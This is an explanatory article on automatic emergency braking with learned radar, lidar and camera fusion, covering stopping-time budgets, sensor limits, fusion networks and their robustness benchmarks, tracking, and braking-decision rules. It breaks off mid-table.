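# Emergency braking with learned radar, lidar and camera fusion: how it decides, why it is hard to audit, and how it is checked

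## What an emergency-braking system has to decide

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car hard, without the driver, when a collision is imminent. Sensors measure what lies ahead, and software works out whether the car is about to hit it and, if so, sends a command to the brakes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists three parts of AEB in its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*: a warning to the driver, automatic braking if the driver does nothing, and extra brake force if the driver presses the pedal too gently.

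Nearly every new car sold in the United States now has automatic emergency braking (AEB). Twenty manufacturers pledged in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, and all had done so by December 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, which uses data that carmakers pool, found that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars of model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those of 2021–2023. It cut crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle by only 9%.

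Those figures describe cars with someone at the wheel. The driver steers, chooses the speed and does almost all the braking, while AEB stays inactive until the last second or two. If the system misses an object, the driver may still brake. In a driverless car, software plans every change of speed, so emergency braking is an extreme case of its normal work, and there is no driver to brake if it misses an object. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in such vehicles, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

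### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead in its lane. This is slightly faster than 43 mph, which WardsAuto gives as the speed of the fastest run in the current IIHS test. Engineers describe the urgency by the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Here it is 50/20, or 2.5 s.

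The car cannot use all of that time, because braking itself takes up road. If the brakes take hold after a delay *t*, a car at speed *v* first covers *v·t* at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. The speed falls evenly to zero over a time *v/a*, so it averages *v*/2, and the car covers another *v*²/2*a*. The stopping distance is therefore

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/2*a*

With firm braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², the second term is 400/16, or 25 m. That leaves 25 m for the first term, which the car covers in 1.25 s. In that time the system has to detect the obstacle, decide to brake and build up force in the brakes.

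Real hardware uses up a good part of the allowance. The trade publication DVN (2026) reported that at an industry workshop near Detroit in March 2026, the carmaker Stellantis used figures of 210 to 340 milliseconds for sensing, fusion and decision, and another 250 for brake build-up. Together these take 0.46 to 0.59 s, which leaves 0.66 to 0.79 s. In that time, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the system only about 20 more images with which to check its first detection.

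Speed erodes the margin quickly, since braking distance grows with its square:

| Speed | Braking distance at 8 m/s² | Time left before the brakes must act, obstacle at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.3 m | 4.4 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 14.1 m | 2.4 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25.0 m | 1.25 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 39.1 m | 0.44 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56.3 m | none |

At 25 m/s the delays in the Stellantis figures already exceed the time available. A slippery road also reduces that time. If the tyres allow only 5 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to brake, which leaves half a second before braking must begin. In the original example, braking just 0.25 s later, at 1.5 s instead of 1.25 s, leaves only 20 m of road, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

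AEB in a car with a driver has to work at whatever speed the driver has chosen. A driverless car can solve the formula for speed and limit itself to what its sensors support. If they reliably detect obstacles only up to 50 m away and the full delay is 0.59 s, the car can stop in time from at most about 24 m/s.

### What radar, lidar and cameras measure

A distance of 50 m is well within the sensors' stated range. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of 66 studies, gives common lidar ranges of up to 200 m, and more than 300 m for the newest radars. Receiving a signal from the obstacle is less difficult than telling what the signal comes from and whether that object is in the way.

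Radar emits radio waves and analyses the echo. Most car radars sweep the frequency of the wave in short bursts, so that the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo gives the distance. Motion also shifts the frequency (the Doppler effect), which gives the speed of approach directly. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, rate radar as robust in rain, fog, dust and poor light, where cameras perform worse. Radar measures direction less well. A beam 2° wide, for instance, spreads to about 1.7 m at a distance of 50 m, half the width of a lane. In nuScenes, a large public set of driving recordings, a vehicle often shows up as fewer than ten radar points.

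Stationary metal objects are hard for radar to tell apart. When a car is travelling at 20 m/s, a stopped lorry, an overhead road sign and a steel plate over a trench all approach it at roughly 20 m/s, so the Doppler shift, which separates moving traffic well, cannot distinguish them. Their height would distinguish them, but conventional car radars do not measure it. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, horizontal angle and speed. NHTSA describes the steel plate as a known engineering challenge for some sensing technologies, and drivers encounter such plates at road works every day.

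Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions, with much finer detail than radar gives. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light. But the beams spread out with distance. If they are 0.2° apart, the points on an object lie about 17 cm apart at 50 m and 35 cm apart at 100 m, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points. A distant pedestrian may return only a handful. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that rain and fog reduce lidar's range by about 25%, and Pandharipande and colleagues show snowflakes filling the point cloud with dense false points.

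A camera records colour, outline and texture, typically 20 to 60 times a second, and is therefore the best of the three at telling a pedestrian from a post. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from the image, and a small nearby object can produce the same image as a large distant one. Glare, darkness and the sudden change of light at a tunnel mouth degrade the picture. At night the headlamps may light only part of a person. According to DVN, the camera picks up only the legs in some pedestrian tests on low beam.

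A system that works well on a dry test track can fail in bad weather. AAA, the American motoring association, tested four popular crossover vehicles in simulated rain on a closed course for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). At 35 mph, the cars hit a stopped vehicle in a third of the runs, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Keeping Assistance Performance Impeded* (2021). The cars are now old, and the collision count does not show which sensor was at fault.

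Since the three sensors fail in different conditions, most carmakers combine them. The usual pair for AEB is a camera and a radar, as in MathWorks' worked engineering example, *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, and DVN's account of the 2026 workshop. Some cars use cameras alone. Electrek (2026) contrasts Tesla's vision-only approach with Volvo's. The vehicles NHTSA tested for its rule included camera-only and camera-and-radar systems.

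Carmakers differ in whether they fit lidar to cars with a driver. The Drive reported that Volvo removed it from its whole range from model year 2026, after disagreements with its supplier, Luminar. The electric EX90 keeps five radars and eight exterior cameras, according to ArenaEV. Rivian told InsideEVs that its R2 would launch with cameras and radar, and Fortune (2025) reported that lidar would follow on later R2 models. According to The Drive, Rivian expects lidar to improve detection of distant objects and detection in difficult conditions. Volvo's decision is weak evidence against that view, because ArenaEV attributes it to Luminar's finances and to trouble integrating the software. Driverless cars generally carry radar, lidar and cameras, because they have no driver to cover for a blind spot.

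### Two ways to be wrong

An emergency-braking system can fail to detect a real obstacle or fail to act on it in time, which is called a missed object or false negative. It can also brake hard when nothing requires it, which is called a false activation, a false positive or, among drivers, phantom braking.

A threshold links the two errors. In the simplest case, radar software reports an object when the power of the received signal exceeds a threshold. Setting it low lets the software detect the faint echo of a pedestrian but also lets in more noise and clutter, while setting it high suppresses the clutter along with some pedestrians. A neural network does much the same at a later stage. It gives each detection a confidence score, and the detection counts only if the score passes a threshold.

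Emergencies are rare, which makes the threshold harder to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 10,000 harmless signs, bridges and parked vehicles for every real emergency, and that its software mistakes one in a thousand of them for a threat. The car would brake needlessly ten times for every real emergency. A designer can reduce the trade-off with better sensors, or by waiting for several consistent measurements before braking, but waiting uses up the 0.66 to 0.79 s that the earlier example leaves.

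Even perfect sensors would not remove false activations, because AEB also has to predict what the driver will do. In the example, the brake command must go out when the time to collision is 1.5 s, and it is based on sensor data that is 0.21 to 0.34 s old. An attentive driver may be just about to swerve at that moment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, raised this objection to the federal rule. It said that drivers typically begin their own manoeuvre before the time to collision falls to 1.7 s, and that at higher speeds steering avoids an obstacle sooner than braking does. NHTSA replied that AEB is a last resort, and that a driver who has been inattentive until then is unlikely to steer to safety. The objection assumes an attentive driver and the reply an inattentive one, but a forward-facing sensor cannot distinguish between them.

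NHTSA concluded from the comments it received that manufacturers mainly reduce false activations by "detuning" AEB at higher speeds, which makes it less ready to intervene. Several companies warned that requiring AEB to avoid contact at those speeds would cause more unnecessary braking. NHTSA pointed to a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that avoided every collision with stopped and slower-moving vehicles up to the proposed test limits. That result shows that current technology can stop in time, but not how often a car tuned this way would brake unnecessarily over years of ordinary driving.

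False activations are dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the driver behind needs 1.5 s to react. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason and stops after 25 m. The follower travels 30 m before its driver reacts and, braking equally hard, another 25 m before it stops. It needs 55 m but has only 45 m, the gap plus the front car's stopping distance. With equal braking, the follower avoids a collision only if the gap in seconds is at least the driver's reaction time, and in dense traffic it often is not.

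The driver of the braking car can do little about a false activation. One second of braking at 8 m/s² takes 29 km/h off the speed, and most of the harm is done by the time the driver understands what is happening. Passengers in a driverless car without pedals could not intervene at all. The balance between missed objects and false activations still differs for the two kinds of vehicle. When there is a driver, a designer can accept some missed objects in return for fewer false activations, because the system only backs up the driver. In a driverless car, no driver is there to brake for an object the system misses.

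### A learned detector, and what it means to audit one

In most modern systems, a neural network detects objects. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions, that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as a list of objects and their positions. Developers train it on recordings in which people or other software have labelled every car and pedestrian. A training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the values until the two agree closely.

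The system learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled examples, not from a description written by an engineer, so its performance depends heavily on those examples. They are scarcest for the situations where AEB needs them most. Pandharipande and colleagues note that reliable labels are hard to obtain for extreme weather, and that recordings of near-collisions are themselves hard to find.

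Auditing a braking decision means tracing it to its reasons and checking those reasons against a requirement. This is straightforward for a hand-written rule. If the rule is to brake when the time to collision falls below a set value, an engineer can look up the value, recompute the time to collision from the log, and check whether the rule was right and whether the car followed it.

Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its stated requirements, for example that a car travelling at 20 m/s stops before it reaches a stationary target 50 m ahead. Validation checks that the system is safe enough in real use, including in situations the requirements don't cover. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Developers commonly score a detector by how well the box it draws around an object overlaps with the object's true outline.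 Pandharipande and colleagues show a case in which a box that leaves part of the object uncovered scores better than a larger box that covers all of it. But the larger box is safer if the car treats everything outside the box as empty road.

With a learned detector, even the reasons for a decision are hard to establish. Suppose the car in the example does not brake, and an engineer can see from the log that the network gave the obstacle a confidence score of 0.4 when the threshold was 0.5. That explains why the car did not brake, but not why the score was 0.4. The score depends on millions of trained values, none of which stands for "stopped lorry" or "wet road" on its own.

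## How a network merges camera, lidar and radar data

A confidence score of 0.4 is even harder to explain when several sensors contribute to it. A fusion network is a neural network that combines data from several kinds of sensor into one set of detections. Its designers can combine the raw measurements, the features a network computes from them, or the finished detections, and this choice determines what an engineer can later read from the log.

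### Three places to combine sensors

The simplest arrangement gives each sensor its own detector and merges their detections. The log might then show a lorry at 50 m with a score of 0.8 from the camera's detector and nothing from the radar's. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* rates this arrangement best for interpretability and for isolating faults, though it generally scores lower on benchmarks. It also loses weak evidence. If the camera and lidar detectors each give the lorry a score of 0.4 and discard anything below 0.5, the merging step receives nothing, even though both sensors picked up the lorry.

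Combining raw data keeps the most information. One method labels each lidar point with the class that an image network assigns to the matching pixel, then runs a detector on the labelled points. An engineer can draw these points over the image to check that they line up. The detector is a single network that processes the combined data, so the log contains no separate result for each sensor.

An intermediate approach merges features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a patch of an image or a cluster of lidar points. Each sensor has its own network to compute features, and a shared network turns the merged features into detections. An engineer can record the features and see where in the scene they are large, but a single number in the list has no fixed meaning. According to the same review, this approach most often gives the highest benchmark accuracy.

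### From pixels and points to one grid

To merge features, the network has to match those that describe the same piece of road. Many designs do this with a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the road seen from above and divided into cells. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes one such network, which most of the 2026 experiments below modify or use for comparison.

BEVFusion takes images from six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. It reduces each image to a coarse map of 32 × 88 positions, each with its own features. For each position, the network then estimates a probability for each of 118 possible distances, half a metre apart, between 1 and 60 m. This technique comes from Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. If *c* stands for the features at one image position and *α* for the probability of distance *d*, the features that the network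 places at that distance are

*c*(*d*) = *α*(*d*) · *c*

Suppose the obstacle in the example is a stopped lorry, and one feature on its rear has the value 10. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to distances of 48, 50 and 52 m, it places values of 2, 5 and 3 at those distances. The less certain the network is about distance, the more it spreads the lorry's features along the line of sight. The network then adds up all the features that fall into the same cell.

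Six cameras produce almost two million such points for each set of images (6 × 32 × 88 × 118). Liu and colleagues found that the existing method of adding them up took more than 500 ms on a desktop graphics card. The car in the example travels 10 m in 500 ms. They cut this step to 12 ms, and their whole network takes 119 ms.

The grid also has a limited range. Philion and Fidler's extends 50 m in each direction, but their distance steps stop at 45 m. A network with those settings could not place the lorry at its true distance until the car had driven the first 5 m. That takes 0.25 s, about a third of the time the braking calculation left for checking a detection.

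Lidar measures distance directly, so BEVFusion doesn't need to estimate it for lidar points. It sorts the points into small boxes 7.5 cm wide, computes features for each box, and flattens each vertical stack of boxes into one cell of a grid viewed from above. An overhead sign and a lorry beneath it then share a cell, and the network can separate them only if the features still contain height information.

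BEVFusion uses no radar, although Liu and colleagues say that others could add it. The distance and direction of a radar echo determine its cell, and the Doppler shift gives the object's radial speed, which is its speed along the line between sensor and object. A single lidar sweep does not measure this. Radial speed leaves out sideways movement, so the radar measures the same 20 m/s for a pedestrian straight ahead who is walking across the road as for the stopped lorry. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys research networks for every pairing of camera, lidar and radar, and for all three together.

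Once all the features are on one grid, BEVFusion stacks them cell by cell and applies convolution, in which small filters pass over the grid and compute new features for each cell from that cell and its neighbours. This lets the network match a camera feature with a lidar feature a cell or two away, which is useful because distances estimated from camera images are often slightly wrong. Other networks use attention, which computes for each cell how much to draw on each of many other positions. Attention can connect features that are further apart, but it usually requires more computation.

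The last part, the detection head, turns the merged grid into a list of objects. For each class, such as car or pedestrian, it produces a map of scores in which a peak marks the likely centre of an object. The height of the peak is the confidence score. The head also estimates the object's size, orientation and speed. For the stopped lorry, the result might be a box 2.5 m wide, 50 m ahead, with a speed of zero and a score of 0.4.

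### How much weight each sensor gets

Camera and lidar are not equally reliable in every part of the scene, so some newer networks compute a separate weighting for each cell. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, use this formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

*F* = [*g·C*/*p* + (1 − *g*)·*L*/*q*] / [*g*/*p* + (1 − *g*)/*q*]

*C* and *L* are the camera and lidar features in the cell, and *F* is the merged feature. A small network computes the gate *g*, between 0 and 1, from inputs that include the density of lidar points, the spread of the camera's distance estimates and the distance from the car. The variances *p* and *q* are the network's own estimates of how uncertain the camera and lidar features are.

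As an invented example, suppose a high feature value indicates a vehicle, and the lorry's cell has a camera feature of 0.9 and a lidar feature of 0.3. In clear weather the network sets *g* = 0.4, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1. The camera's weight is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the lidar's is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the camera has 12% of the total weight and the merged feature is 0.37. In fog the network might raise *g* to 0.7 and *q* to 1.0. The weights become 1.4 and 0.3, the camera's share rises to 82%, and the merged feature is 0.79.

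The two sensors' features are the same in both cases, and only the network's estimate of their reliability has changed. That estimate can be wrong. If a dark lorry reflects few laser pulses and the network still sets *q* at 0.1, the camera's correct evidence has very little effect on the result.

An engineer can log *g*, *p* and *q*, but they do not show how much each sensor contributed to a detection. MambaFusion applies attention before the weighting, so the "camera" features already contain lidar data. Training also does not compare the variances with the sensors' actual errors. Only one term in the training formula refers directly to the variances, and it pulls both towards 1.

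In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) describe Grace-BEV, a network that has two routes from image to grid, one guided by lidar and one independent of it, and learns how to mix them. They warn that the mixing weight is not a calibrated measure of lidar reliability. The lidar-guided route received an average weight of 0.81 with every sensor working, and still received about 0.49 with the lidar switched off completely.

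Weights are more useful when they are trained directly on their own labels. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to an existing lidar and 4D radar network, and had the new part estimate how reliable each region of the image was. They scored how well the network detected cars in K-Radar, a set of recordings from real roads in good and bad weather. The three-sensor network scored 78.6 without any reliability estimate, and 76.4 when it learned the estimate only from detection results. They then labelled recordings by whether snow, rain or fog obscured the picture, and trained the estimate directly on those labels. The score rose to 80.2, and to 82.0 when they also allowed for small alignment errors between the sensors.

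### What training rewards

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the labels. MambaFusion's loss is a weighted sum of seven terms, none of which measures whether the car should have braked. Three cover the main task: the object's class, the position and size of its box, and how well the box overlaps the true one. The other four concern the sensor variances, physical plausibility, the refinement of confidence scores, and consistency over time.

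The loss is also an average over many objects, so small gains on common ones can outweigh a serious error on a rare one. Suppose a simple classification loss is −ln(*s*), where *s* is the network's score for the correct class. An adjustment might lower the loss by 0.01 for each of 999 ordinary cars, a total of 9.99, but cut the score of one stopped lorry from 0.6 to 0.2, which raises the loss by ln(3), or 1.10. The total still falls by 8.89, so training pushes the network towards the adjustment, even though the lorry's score has dropped below a threshold of 0.5. A developer could give extra weight to objects in the car's path, but MambaFusion's loss contains no such term.

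The usual benchmark score, mean average precision (mAP), has a similar weakness. It measures how well a detector finds real objects without reporting false ones, averaged over object classes and confidence thresholds, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A car brakes using one threshold, and mAP does not show how many objects the network misses at that threshold. It also gives a vehicle behind the car the same weight as one in front. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuScenes counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true one, and averages the score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A lorry that the network places 3 m too far to the side, probably in the next lane, still counts as found under the 4 m limit.

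MambaFusion scores 74.9 on nuScenes overall, but 93.4 for pedestrians and only 32.8 for construction vehicles, which make up 0.7% of the training labels. It scores 80.0 for objects within 20 m and 56.0 for those beyond 30 m. In the example, the system must send the brake command when the lorry is 30 m away, so the network has to detect the lorry beyond 30 m, where it scores lowest.

### Misalignment, delay and bad weather

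Merging features on a grid works only if the software knows exactly where each sensor points. Vibration and heat gradually shift the sensors' mountings, and Narayanan and colleagues cite studies that found drifts of 0.5° to 2°. At 50 m, an error of 1° shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 0.87 m, and an error of 2° shifts it by 1.75 m, about half a lane. When Dong and colleagues misaligned the camera and lidar by 2° and 20 cm, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 69.2 to 46.8.

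A network can learn to correct part of the error. Narayanan and colleagues added a module that estimates the offset by comparing camera and lidar features. They measured its effect with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. An error of 1° and 10 cm lowered their network's score by 5.3 points without the module and 3.2 with it.

Delays between sensors have a similar effect. At 20 m/s, a car travels 1 m during a 50 ms gap between a camera image and a lidar sweep. The software can correct for the car's own known movement, but an oncoming car at the same speed moves another metre in that time. When Zhang and colleagues delayed one sensor by one, two and three frames, Grace-BEV continued to score higher than standard BEVFusion as the delay grew.

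Bad weather can degrade several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion in simulated weather at five levels of severity and compared it with CenterPoint, a detector that uses lidar alone. The table gives mAP:

| Simulated condition | BEVFusion, mildest | BEVFusion, middle | BEVFusion, severest | Lidar only, severest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 63.7 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 56.3 |
| Strong sunlight | 65.2 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 54.3 |
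| Fog | 65.6 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Rain | 65.5 | 57.4 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Snow | 59.4 | 28.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Fusion helps a great deal in fog and at night, but hardly at all in the heaviest rain. In the second most severe snow, the fusion network scored 7.0 and lidar alone scored 11.9, so adding camera data lowered the score. Results depend largely on the severity chosen for the test. Narayanan and colleagues list a single snow score of 62.8 for BEVFusion, higher than Zhang and colleagues found even in the mildest snow.

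In real weather too, adding a sensor can make a network perform worse. Park and colleagues looked separately at the K-Radar recordings in which snow, rain or fog completely obscured the camera image. On these, one lidar–radar network scored 59.0 without a camera and 55.6 with one. Another network's score fell from 38.8 to as low as 25.4 when a camera was added. Weighting the image by its estimated reliability brought the scores back to 59.0 and 38.4, roughly the same as without a camera. When the weather obscured only part of the image, adding the weighted image raised the scores above those for lidar and radar alone, by 3.7 points for the first network and 1.5 for the second.

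### Losing a sensor

Standard BEVFusion fails completely when the lidar sends no data. Zhang and colleagues measured a mean average precision (mAP) of 66.9 with all sensors, 56.2 without cameras and 0.0 without lidar. A camera-only detector reached 32.6 on the same recordings, so the images still held useful information. But the fusion network had always received lidar data in training and had learned to depend on it.

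Switching sensors off at random during training, the obvious remedy, worked poorly for standard BEVFusion. Zhang and colleagues gave the network both sensors half the time, only cameras a quarter of the time and only lidar the other quarter. This raised its score without lidar to just 12.1 and cut its score with both sensors by more than ten points. Grace-BEV did better by training in stages. It first learned to detect objects from images alone, then to merge the sensor data while most of the network stayed fixed. Finally, the whole network was trained together.

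MambaFusion also trained with sensors switched off at random. It kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar, which works out at the scores in the last row:

| Network | All sensors | No cameras | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, standard training | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion, sensors switched off at random | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |
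| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 63.8 | 50.4 |

The first three rows come from one laboratory and are directly comparable. MambaFusion has a different design and uses eight successive frames, so its lead does not show that its training method is better.

A dead sensor is at least easy to detect, and the car can warn its driver or, if it is driverless, stop. A sensor that still sends some data is a harder case, and experiments on it have given conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues removed all but four of the lidar's 32 beams, and BEVFusion scored 41.2. Dong and colleagues ran nearly the same test with four or eight beams (their paper gives both numbers), and BEVFusion scored 12.1. The 29-point gap suggests that the details of the simulated fault, or of how each group trained its copy of BEVFusion, matter as much as the fault itself.

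### Repairs that leave the detector unchanged

Retraining a detector means testing it all over again, so some researchers leave the original network unchanged and train only a small added module.

Dong and colleagues added a module between BEVFusion's merged grid and its detection head. The module learns to correct features that a sensor fault has distorted, and it lengthens the computation from 70.9 to 76.6 ms. It raised mAP from 58.8 to 63.2 in simulated darkness, and from 12.1 to 17.5 with thinned-out lidar data. The second score is still very poor, because the module cannot recover measurements that the lidar never made.

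*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) stores features from the last six frames and uses them to predict missing ones. In the paper's test, camera and lidar data dropped out independently, each with the same probability. At a dropout probability of 30%, both were missing 9% of the time, and BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.7 to 43.3. Adding the module raised it to 50.6. At 50%, the gain was smaller, from 27.7 to 31.4.

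This method is limited for emergency braking because the stored frames won't show a child who steps into the road while both sensors are out. Random dropouts are also easier to handle than many real faults, such as mud on a lens, which lasts far longer than six frames.

The two modules differ in how much of the earlier testing remains valid. ModalPatch does not change the features when both sensors are working, so the detector's previous results in that condition still hold. Dong and colleagues' module processes every frame, and it raised the mAP from 69.2 to 69.5 even with undamaged data, so an engineer would have to repeat the tests for normal conditions too.

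### From benchmarks to production cars

Much less is known about the networks in cars on the road. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* describes merging features as the dominant approach in practical driving systems, but the review could not include carmakers' unpublished work, so it has little evidence for this.

The benchmarks also use different sensors from most AEB systems, which usually have a camera and radar. The nuScenes experiments above use six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Park and colleagues tested a research network called CRN on K-Radar, where it scored 41.5 with camera and radar and 66.4 after they added lidar. They had to discard the radar's height measurements to suit the network's design, so the camera-radar score may understate what those sensors can do. Driverless cars are closer to the benchmarks, but carry far more equipment. Liu and colleagues reported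 that Waymo's vehicles in 2022 had 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars.

The networks also differ in speed. MambaFusion processes 13.4 frames a second on a data-centre processor, and the best of Park and colleagues' three-sensor networks about four. The 0.66 to 0.79 s available for checking a first detection is enough for roughly ten further results from MambaFusion and three from Park and colleagues' network. A production system has to run on a smaller computer.

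Dong and colleagues also ran BEVFusion, without retraining it, on their own car, which had one forward camera and one 32-beam lidar. On 200 frames of city driving, its mAP was 32.9 by day and 24.1 at night, compared with 69.2 on nuScenes. Adding their module raised the day and night scores to 35.3 and 29.2. The sample is small and the car had five fewer cameras than the network was designed for, but the drop from the nuScenes score is far larger than the gains from the module.

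## From detected objects to a brake command

A fusion network lists the objects in each frame. Further software works out whether a lorry in this frame is the same one as in the last frame and whether the car is going to hit it, then decides whether to brake, usually by rules that engineers have written.

In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) set out such rules for a back-up brake on a test vehicle in Munich. Their system groups raw lidar points into objects without a neural network, but the later steps would also work on a network's detections. They tested the braking rule in simulation at 3 to 30 km/h, well below the example car's 72 km/h.

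### Matching detections to tracks

The software keeps a running record, called a track, of each object's position, speed and class. When a new list of detections arrives, the software predicts where each tracked object should now be and pairs the predictions with the detections, a step engineers call association.

Pairing each detection with the nearest track can go wrong. Suppose the software predicts a motorcycle at 48 m and a lorry at 50 m, and the network detects objects at 49.1 m and 52 m. The first detection is nearest to the lorry's track, but that pairing leaves the motorcycle with the detection at 52 m, and the errors total 4.9 m. The opposite pairing totals 3.1 m. Pan and colleagues use the Hungarian method, which finds the pairing with the smallest total error.

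A detection that matches no existing track starts a new track. If a track receives no detection, the software typically continues it on prediction alone for a few frames and then deletes it.

### Smoothing position and speed

Detected positions jump around from frame to frame, so the software combines each one with a prediction of where the object should be. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which weights the detection and the prediction according to how uncertain each is.

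In the example, the lorry was 50 m away and the gap was closing at 20 m/s. A tenth of a second later the filter predicts a distance of 48 m, but the network reports 47 m. Assume that the prediction has a typical error of 1 m and the detection one of 0.5 m. Squaring these gives variances of 1.0 and 0.25, and the weight on the new detection, called the gain, is

*K* = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8

The estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the detection, which puts it at 48 + 0.8 × (47 − 48) = 47.2 m. Its variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 1.0 = 0.2 m², a typical error of 0.45 m.

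The filter also corrects the speed, because a lorry that is closer than expected is probably approaching faster than expected. If the earlier speed estimate had a typical error of 2 m/s, unrelated to the error in distance, the covariance between predicted distance and speed is −0.1 × 2² = −0.4. The gain for speed is then −0.4/1.25 = −0.32, and the new estimate is 20 + 0.32 = 20.32 m/s. Its typical error falls only from 2 to 1.97 m/s. The filter therefore needs several frames to estimate speed reliably from positions alone, and radar helps by measuring speed directly.

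The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent from one frame to the next, but a network's errors often aren't, because successive images are nearly identical. If the network places the lorry 2 m too far away in every frame, the filter settles on a distance 2 m too long while its estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking.

### Judging whether the paths cross

An object matters only if it will be in the car's way when the car gets there. Pan and colleagues draw a corridor along the planned path, as wide as the strip of road the car's body will pass over. They then calculate where each object will be when the front of the car reaches it.

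A pedestrian 0.5 m wide overlaps a corridor 2 m wide if the pedestrian's centre is within 1.25 m of the corridor's middle. A pedestrian who is 50 m ahead of the car, 4 m to the left and walking towards its path at 1.5 m/s will cover 3.75 m in 2.5 s. The pedestrian will then be 0.25 m from the middle, directly in front of the car. If the tracker estimates the walking speed at 1 m/s, an error of only 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is 1.5 m from the middle, just outside the corridor.

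The shape of the corridor also affects whether the car stops in time. Pan and colleagues simulated a car on straight roads and tight turns, with a cylinder standing at the outer edge of its path, and compared three ways of drawing the corridor. When they traced all four corners of the car, it detected the cylinder and stopped in time in every run. With a simple parallelogram, it always detected the cylinder, but in 36.1% of runs it did so too late to avoid a collision. With a strip traced from only the two rear corners, it missed the cylinder in 57.7% of runs. These failures occurred because the front of a car swings wider than the back on a tight turn, a cause that is easy to find and does not involve a neural network.

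### Choosing no, partial or full braking

The last step converts distance and speed into a command. MathWorks' example compares the time to collision with the time the car needs to stop, which is its speed divided by its deceleration. As the time to collision falls, the software warns the driver, then applies two stages of partial braking, then full braking. In one simulated test, a child steps out from behind parked vehicles. The system detects the child 2.3 s into the run, starts partial braking at 2.4 s, and stops the car at 3.9 s with 2.4 m to spare.

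Such a rule brakes early. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s² the stopping time is 2.5 s, so full braking would begin with the lorry 50 m away, although the car needs only 25 m to stop. The margin is generous, but the car would brake hard while an attentive driver could still steer round the lorry.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use a rule that combines the time to collision (TTC) with a warning index (WI). For a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and a car at speed *v*,

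TTC = *d*/*v*

WI = (*d* − *d*<sub>br</sub>) / (*v·T*<sub>h</sub>), where *d*<sub>br</sub> = *v·T*<sub>s</sub> + *u·v*²/2*a*

*d*<sub>br</sub> is the stopping distance from the earlier formula, with *T*<sub>s</sub> as the delay and an added factor *u* for road friction. *T*<sub>h</sub> is a human driver's reaction time, set at 2 s. The index therefore compares the spare distance with the distance the car covers while a driver reacts. When the index is zero, the car has only just enough room to stop.

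The rule has a threshold for each measure. The car doesn't brake if both measures are above their thresholds, brakes lightly if only one is at or below its threshold, and brakes fully if both are. The table applies the rule to the car at 20 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², no system delay, and illustrative thresholds of 2 s and 0.25. It leaves out the small loss of speed from light braking.

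| Distance to lorry | Time to collision | Warning index | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 0.63 | none |
| 40 m | 2.0 s | 0.38 | light braking |
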